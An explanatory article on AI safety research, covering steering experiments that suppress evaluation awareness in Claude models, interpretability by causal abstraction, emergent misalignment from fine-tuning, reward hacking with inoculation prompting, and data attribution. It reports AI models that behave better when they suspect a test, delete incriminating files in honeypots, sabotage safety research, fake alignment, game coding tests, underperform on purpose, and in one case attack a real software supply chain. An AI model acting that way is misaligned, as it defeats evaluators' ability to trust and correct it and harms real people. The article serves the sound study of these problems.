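Anthropic used fourteen directions that seemed likely to represent evaluation awareness. Four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. For example, the company subtracted the model's activations on "The following is a real scenario" from those on "The following is a fictional scenario". The other ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it, and the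 labels here included "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Four of these features had become more active on misalignment tests during training.

The main test consisted of 100 honeypots, which are invented scenarios that give the model an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Anthropic suppressed one direction at a time, at every token. It chose the strength by trial and error, because a weak push does nothing and a strong one produces nonsense, and it excluded garbled responses. It also tried two other sets of scenarios:

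| Test | Awareness voiced, no steering | Misaligned, no steering | Misaligned, awareness suppressed | Misaligned, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

All fourteen directions reduced voiced awareness in the honeypots, but with some of them the model still took no misaligned actions. As a control, Anthropic suppressed ten random features with the same strength, which reduced voiced awareness less and produced no misaligned actions. Chance could explain one or two misaligned actions in 100 runs but is unlikely to explain eight or nine, although picking the highest of fourteen results tends to overstate the effect.

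In one honeypot scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works for a company that has been sharing trade secrets with students, and it can delete the files unobserved during a maintenance window. Normally, the model refused to delete them and didn't mention a test. When Anthropic suppressed a direction in its activations that contrasts testing with ordinary conversation, the model deleted the files. This suggests that awareness of being tested can affect behaviour even when the model doesn't voice it.

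The estimated share of Sonnet 4.5's improvement that depends on awareness differs greatly between the tests. In the honeypots, misaligned actions had fallen from about 11% in Sonnet 4 to zero, and steering with the most effective direction restored roughly four fifths of the earlier rate. In the sabotage test, suppressing awareness reversed only a few points of an improvement of more than 40. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness but that much of the improvement is genuine. An earlier training snapshot was more sensitive to the steering and sometimes behaved worse than Sonnet 4, which also suggests that later training improved more than the model's ability to spot tests.

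### What else the steering may have changed

Steering can put the network into states that no real prompt would produce, and the model may then misbehave simply because it is impaired. The random features are a good but incomplete control for this. Anthropic matched them in size to the other features, but not to the directions from contrasting prompts, so the file-deletion example had no exact control. The steered model also deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should, which was unusual for a misaligned response. Anthropic acknowledged that the steering might have degraded the model's reasoning.

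Researchers can check whether a direction matters in natural states by looking at ordinary variation between runs. Anthropic ran the 100 honeypots ten times each on the earlier snapshot, without steering. Among runs in which the model voiced no awareness, the activity of four suspected features predicted misaligned behaviour better than chance, but only weakly. The features therefore probably play some role in normal operation, though they explain little of the variation between runs.

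Another objection is that a direction may represent more than its label. If a direction represented both "this is a test" and "this is wrong", suppressing it would increase misconduct even if awareness of being tested had no effect. Anthropic replied that its contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour and that the features showed no obvious connection with ethics. This makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a feature for "fake or suspicious content" might help a model recognise fraud as well as staged tests.

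A longer scenario provides some evidence that the steering didn't erase the model's knowledge of the rules. An AI auditor gave Sonnet 4.5 an incentive to train a system on user data marked "Do Not Use". The model normally refused, but with the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it used the data while writing that this violated the policy.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that simple classifiers could reliably detect evaluation awareness from activations, but that steering along the classifiers' directions had little effect on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder worked moderately well. A direction can correlate with awareness without being the one that later layers use, so a null result from steering is weak evidence that awareness has no influence on behaviour.

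A more demanding check is to try the method on a model whose behaviour in and out of tests is already known, just as an advertising estimate can be tested against a randomised experiment. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua describes training models to act differently in evaluations for this purpose. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Hua and colleagues could make a model's outputs more like those in deployment by changing its activations. This success may not carry over to ordinary models, because a difference that researchers deliberately trained into a model could have a simpler internal cause than one that emerged by itself.

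### Later models and the figures for late 2026

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed honeypot-like scenarios from training. The model still said it was being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did, but steering its activations to suppress this awareness changed its behaviour less. Misaligned actions rose slightly in a blackmail test and did not rise in tests of sabotage and financial crime. In longer audits, suppressing random features also increased misaligned behaviour, though less strongly, so part of the effect came from steering itself. The directions and tests differed from those used for Sonnet 4.5, so the comparison between the models is approximate. Steering did not significantly change scores on a biology benchmark, which is some evidence against a general loss of ability.

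Suppressing Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the system's operator. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes two interpretations from Anthropic. The model might be more willing to assist misuse in real deployment than in tests, or checking for signs of a test might be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also check with real users. Mowshowitz also notes that steering reduced voiced awareness more than unvoiced awareness. If some awareness remained, the experiment underestimates the effect of removing it completely.

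The effect has not consistently weakened in newer models. Anthropic found that suppression increased deceptive behaviour more in Claude Mythos Preview than in other recent models. The internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, could largely distinguish tests from real use, but Anthropic saw only modest effects on its behaviour.

Models now very often consider that they might be being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's audits used a stricter measure, which counts a transcript only if an AI judge concludes from the internal readouts that evaluation awareness shaped a concrete choice. The share of transcripts that met this standard was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1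 and 32% for Opus 5, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

Neither figure measures a causal effect. The 43% comes from a judge's interpretation of a run, not from comparing it with the same run without awareness. Cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

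A model's suspicion that it is being tested can accompany worse behaviour as well as better, so the direction of its effect is an open question. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people unconnected with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated reruns of the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. This reasoning may not have caused the attacks, because the model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts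 to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

A single variable for whether a model thinks it is being tested may also be too crude. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models at OpenAI did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's true purpose and telling it a false one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions.

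### When a simple model describes a network correctly

The steering experiments test for a single causal link, from awareness to behaviour. A fuller explanation would be a small structural equation model of what the network computes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2023) specifies when such a model is correct. Each variable in the small model must correspond to some part of the network, and changing the variable must have the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the network.

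An interchange intervention resembles activation patching but tests a hypothesis by comparing the result with a prediction. Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the hypothesis is that one part of it stores $a+b$. The analyst runs the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 7, then repeats the first run but replaces that part's state with its state from the second. If the hypothesis is right, the stored sum becomes 9 and the network should output $9+3=12$. If the part stores $b+c$ instead, the output will be $1+12=13$.

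A variable may be spread across several neurons. For example, one neuron might hold $a+b+c$ and another $a+b-c$, so that $a+b$ is their average. Geiger and colleagues handle this by converting the activations to new coordinates, making the swap there and converting back.

Under the strict definition, the small model either is a causal abstraction of the network or isn't. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) says this makes partly correct explanations difficult to assess. In practice, researchers settle for approximate abstraction, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps in which the network does what the small model predicts. If 92 of 100 swaps match the prediction, the accuracy is 0.92. This average can hide a systematic failure, because the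 eight misses might include every case in which the sum exceeds 20. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the circuits that researchers find (sets of components that together produce a behaviour) typically explain 60–80% of the variation in behaviour, so exceptions are common.

An interchange test for evaluation awareness would copy the relevant state from a realistic scenario into an artificial one, then check whether the model acts as it does when it treats a situation as real. Steering is a less precise test because it subtracts the same amount everywhere, whatever the state was before, and provides no prediction of what the model should do instead.

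### Different explanations that pass the same tests

Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in a setting simple enough to list and test every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the interchange test with an accuracy of 1, and the same algorithm could match more than one part of the network equally well.

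A small extension of the adding example shows how this can happen. Suppose one part of the network stores $a+b$, another stores $b+c$, and the output is

$$(a+b)+(b+c)-b.$$

Swapping the part that holds $a+b$ gives 12, as if the network first added $a$ and $b$ and then added $c$. Swapping the part that holds $b+c$ gives 13, as if it first added $b$ and $c$ and then $a$. Each explanation passes every test of its own variable, but they describe different calculations. If the analyst swaps both parts at once, the output is $9+12-2=19$, which neither explanation predicts.

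When several explanations fit the same results, researchers can test combinations of changes and require an explanation to meet several criteria at once. If the remaining explanations all make the same predictions, an engineer who only wants to know the effect of a change like those already tested can reasonably use any of them. For new kinds of change, the choice between explanations depends on assumptions, and *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should state these whenever they make causal claims about a network's internals.

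Anthropic's results also have two possible explanations. The suppressed directions might represent "this is a test", or they might represent "something here is suspicious", which covers both staged scenarios and real fraud. The two occur together in a honeypot, much as the floor and the pill do in DeepMind's maze, so suppressing either representation could increase misconduct. If the directions represent only tests, they will be inactive when the model meets a real and convincing opportunity for fraud in ordinary use, and the model may behave worse than it did in the evaluation. If they represent suspicion in general, they will be active there too and will continue to restrain the model. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could measure the directions' activity on records of real misuse and on staged scenarios that contain no wrongdoing, then suppress the directions in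 both.

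## Finding which part of training caused a behaviour

Changing a model's activations can show what drives a behaviour, but not why training produced it. To learn why, researchers have to change the training and compare the resulting models. OpenAI published no such comparison for the GPT-4o update. The clearest evidence comes from smaller experiments, in which a narrow change to the training data had unexpectedly broad effects.

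### Insecure code and its controls

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they continued its training, on a small extra dataset of 6,000 coding requests. Each request came with an answer that had a security hole and didn't mention it. As expected, the new model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as advising a user who was fed up with her husband to consider a hitman. Another model classified 20% of its answers to eight open questions as misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%. The team first reported this effect in February 2025 and called it emergent misalignment.

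The comparison with the original model shows that the fine-tuning caused the change, but not which feature of the data was responsible. Betley and colleagues therefore trained other models on control datasets:

| Training data | Broad misalignment? | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, no warning | Yes | – |
| Secure code, same requests | No | Any fine-tuning on code wears away safety training |
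| Compliance with harmful requests | Not to a similar degree | The model has merely stopped refusing |
| The same insecure code, requested for purposes such as teaching | No | Insecure code is harmful whatever the context |

The teaching control is the most informative because only the requests differ, while the answers stay the same. An assistant that adds a security hole to a program without telling the user looks malicious, or at least careless, but the same answer is helpful if the user asked for flawed code to show a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the model learns the intent implied by the examples and then shows the same intent in other contexts.

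A second dataset fits this explanation. It consisted of 14,927 number sequences from a model instructed to be "evil and misaligned", but did not include those instructions. The numbers often had bad associations, such as 666. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on these sequences, but not after training on sequences from a model given no instructions or told to be helpful. The effect was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training data.

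That dependence on format suggests that the model in the teaching control might have learned to misbehave only when a request mentions teaching, in which case ordinary questions would miss the problem. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conditional misalignment* by wrapping the test questions in a note about preparing class materials. GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with the note and almost never without it. Models trained on secure code almost never gave misaligned answers in either case.

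So the insecure code does some harm even with an innocent pretext. But GPT-4.1's 7.1% with the pretext is far below its 50% without it, and GPT-4o's figure with the pretext was only 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but implied intent still looks like the main cause.

### Permission to cheat

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of a more realistic source of misalignment, reward hacking. Models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes get a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. Anthropic found that models that learned to do this in coding exercises also began to sabotage safety research and fake agreement with their developers' goals. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, standard safety training made the model behave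 well in chat but left it misaligned in programming.

Anthropic then changed the prompt that accompanied the exercises so that it described reward hacking as acceptable, a technique known as inoculation prompting. The model still cheated as much as before, but it showed no more sabotage or other misaligned behaviour than a model that had never learned to cheat. Since the amount of cheating was the same, it can't explain the difference in misalignment. As with the insecure code, the misalignment depended on what cheating meant in the context where the model learned it.

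In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the result outside Anthropic. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and a prompt that hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. On an average of ten measures of misalignment, five runs without the inoculation prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36, while runs with it scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. However, they also cite a replication from the UK AI Security Institute that found no measurable benefit on the models it tested.

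They also tried to give the model the same message before the exercises, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model's answers then favoured reward hacking, even in debates designed to change them. After the later training, the four runs with these documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than every run without them ($p=0.008$, the smallest value possible with so few runs). The model's answers would therefore have misled an engineer who relied on them to predict whether the later training would be safe.

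Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents were too weak to break an association between cheating and misconduct that the model had learned from its original training data. The documents may even have strengthened that association. A similar set of documents did work when it created a new association between reward hacking and a particular approach to ethics. A model's statements about a behaviour are therefore a poor guide to what it will learn from practising that behaviour.

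A model trained with an inoculation prompt can also remain misaligned under some prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Without a prompt, the model behaved much better than one trained without inoculation. But harmless prompts, such as one asking it to be "maximally truth-seeking", brought the misalignment back. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation prompt present at test time, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to Anthropic's method.

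### The effect of removing some data

These experiments each tested one explanation that the researchers already had in mind. A developer with a million training examples may have no idea which ones to suspect. Training-data attribution tries to estimate how much each example, or group of examples, contributed to a behaviour. Let $\phi$ be a measure of the behaviour, such as the share of harmful answers, and let $\theta(D,\xi)$ be the model that results from training on data $D$ with random seed $\xi$. The effect of a subset $S$ is

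$$
\tau(S)=\mathbb{E}_\xi\bigl[\phi(\theta(D,\xi))\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_\xi\bigl[\phi(\theta(D\setminus S,\xi))\bigr].
$$

The effect of $S$ is the average difference between models trained with and without it. The random seed sets details such as the order of the examples, and averaging over seeds keeps an analyst from mistaking chance variation for an effect of $S$.

Retraining measures $\tau$ directly, but testing each of 5,900 examples with 12 seeds would take 70,800 training runs. Even then, the effect of most single examples would probably be smaller than the remaining noise.

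Influence functions estimate the answer from a single trained model. They calculate what would happen if one example $z$ counted slightly more in training:

$$
\frac{d\phi}{dw_z}=-\nabla\phi^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z).
$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell(z)$ describes how the example changes the model's parameters. The matrix $H$ describes how strongly the rest of the data limits that change in each direction, and $\nabla\phi$ describes how the behaviour changes with the parameters.

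For example, suppose a model with one parameter learns the average of 1, 2, 3 and 10, which is 4, by minimising half the squared error. The example 10 has a gradient of $4-10=-6$, and $H$ is 4, so its influence on the average is $6/4=1.5$. The formula therefore predicts an average of 2.5 without it, but the true average is 2. The prediction is off because the formula describes a tiny change in an example's weight, and removing the example is a large change. Removing one example from a big dataset is a small change, but removing a fifth of the data is still a large one.

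Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested such estimates by retraining. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and trained again with 12 seeds:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
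| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The 20% with the highest estimated influence | about 40% |
| The 20% with the lowest estimated influence | almost 55% |

The estimates contain information about which examples caused the misalignment, because removing examples at random did almost nothing. They also worked better than a classifier that scored how harmful each example was. But removing the most influential fifth of the examples is a weak remedy, since it leaves eight ninths of the misalignment in place.

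The estimates also carried over poorly to other models. For the career and education data, two models' influence scores were sometimes negatively correlated, whereas scores from two runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Scores from another model generally worked less well for choosing which examples to remove from OLMo's training data.

Training on a random 5% of the bad advice (295 examples) produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. If almost any 295 examples are enough, removing one of the 5,900 changes almost nothing, even though together they cause the whole effect. The examples are redundant, like backup components inside a network, so adding up their individual scores doesn't give their combined effect. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect interactions between types of example.

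### Predictions from persona vectors

A faster method is to examine the model's activations before any fine-tuning. A persona vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as being evil or sycophantic. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions extracted early in OLMo 3's original training still steer the finished model towards the trait. Fine-tuning on bad examples may therefore amplify a character that the model already contains. Betley and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because fine-tuning on insecure code also produced misalignment in a model with no safety training.

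To predict the effect of an example with request $x$ and answer $y$, the analyst compares $y$ with the answer $y'$ that the model would have given anyway. If $a$ stands for the activations and $v$ for the persona vector, the score is

$$
v\cdot\bigl[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\bigr].
$$

A high score means the training answer is further in the "evil" direction than the model's own answer. This could also explain the teaching control. If a user asks for insecure code, the model's own answer may well contain insecure code, so the difference would be small. Without that request, the model would normally write secure code, so the difference would be larger.

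In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) compared this score with influence functions on datasets that were half harmful and half benign, using retraining as the standard. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with the persona score, 57 seconds with a simpler version that leaves out $y'$, and 1,161 seconds with influence functions, not counting the time to compute $H^{-1}$. The persona methods did better than influence functions when the harmful examples resembled the behaviour in question, such as bad medical advice. They became unreliable when the link was less obvious, although developers most need to find such links in advance. On a dataset of wrong answers to school maths problems, the simpler version sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, presumably because wrong answers to maths problems don't resemble evil behaviour.

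The most accurate method in these tests combined the two approaches by calculating each example's influence on the persona vector, but it was as slow as ordinary influence functions. On a real dataset of assistant conversations, the simplest method was enough. Training on the 5% of examples rated safest by this method gave the same score (67) for following instructions as training on the full dataset, and reduced the score for evil answers from about 2.3 to 0.8.

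### Extrapolating from small training runs

Data attribution estimates how existing training examples affected a model's behaviour. Engineers also need to know whether a new component or data source will help before they start a full training run. They usually test it on a small model first, but a change that hurts a small model can help a large one.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, train the changed model at several small sizes and extrapolate. They assume that its prediction error, or loss, follows a power law,

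$$
L=\theta_1N^{\theta_2}D^{\theta_3},
$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the amount of data. Taking logarithms makes this a linear regression. Suppose the loss is 1.00 at a tenth of full scale and 0.80 at half scale. A power law through these two points predicts 0.727 at full scale, which would beat an existing model with a loss of 0.74 by 1.8%.

Chen and colleagues tested 41 changes on three families of recommender, called HSTU, Wukong and a version of the language model Llama. They count a change to HSTU as beneficial if it reduces the loss by more than 1%, and predict a benefit if its estimated probability exceeds 90%. For the other two families, where effects are smaller, the margin is 0.05%. Applying the 90% rule to all their published probabilities gives these numbers of correct predictions:

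| Largest training run used | HSTU (30 changes) | Wukong (7) | Llama (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 of full scale | 26 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 of full scale | 27 | 5 | 2, plus one exactly at 90% |
| 0.6 of full scale | 28 | 7 | 4 |

For HSTU, predicting that no change would help would have been right 19 times out of 30, so 27 correct predictions is a real improvement. But several beneficial changes only just passed the threshold. At half scale, only 4 of the 11 beneficial changes would have passed a threshold of 92% instead of 90%.

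The stated probabilities are also too close to 0% or 100%. For one change to Wukong's learning rate, adding one more run changed the estimated probability of a benefit from 0.1% to 99.3%. One reason is that the formula accounts for uncertainty about the curve but not for random variation in the full-scale run. The power law can also fail altogether, as it did when Chen and colleagues added film genres to the training data of a very small language model.

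The compute saved depends on whether the model shrinks along with the data. If they shrink together, a half-scale run uses about a quarter of the compute of a full run, and the five runs up to half scale use 55% in total. Adding a run at 0.6 scale raises the total to 91%. For Llama, only the data shrank, so the five runs would use about one and a half times as much compute as testing the change at full scale.

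Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Scaling*, save more compute by training one small version each of the current and changed models, and predicting the difference between them. This reduced compute by 88% and 79% on two ranking models at Meta. For the simpler model, the average error was smaller than the normal variation between repeated runs, and the method correctly ranked all six changes whose effects exceeded that variation. For the larger model, the errors for predicted clicks were about twice the normal variation when using the raw differences. Extrapolating the training curves brought the errors below the normal variation, though the test covered only seven changes.

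Both methods predict loss on recorded data, which is a proxy for what users will do. Even on recorded data, the effect of a change can depend on the measure. The HSTU change that reduced loss most, by 7.3%, raised the share of cases where the right film appeared in the top ten by only 0.5%. Another change reduced loss by 0.8%, too little to count as beneficial, but raised that share by 1.0%.

### From small experiments to a full training programme

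A laboratory's training data come from many sources, and the effect of one source can depend on the others. Betley and colleagues cite earlier work in which insecure code had to make up at least 75% of the data to produce emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in ordinary conversations mostly hid the misalignment. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o looked safe on plain questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for them as a Python string. On some questions, adding more insecure code reduced misalignment. An estimate of a dataset's effect by itself can therefore be wrong for a mixture, and a test with ordinary questions may not reveal the error.

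Variation between runs can be just as misleading. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, models that differed only in their random seed took on an unwanted persona in 0% to 90% of their answers to the same prompt. A laboratory can repeat a small fine-tuning run a dozen times to average out such differences, but it can rarely afford to repeat the full training of its largest model. Even if it knew the average effect exactly, it would still be uncertain about the effect on the one model it releases.

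The details of training can also change the result. In a separate study of inoculation prompting, Anthropic found that it was hard to predict which prompts would work, and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

Model size may be the hardest difference to allow for. Loss tends to change smoothly as models grow, which is why extrapolation works as well as it does for recommenders, but harmful behaviour may not change smoothly. Betley and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment in weaker models, 20% in GPT-4o and about 50% in GPT-4.1. A developer who had tried the insecure-code data only on a weak model would have had little reason to worry about training a strong one on it.
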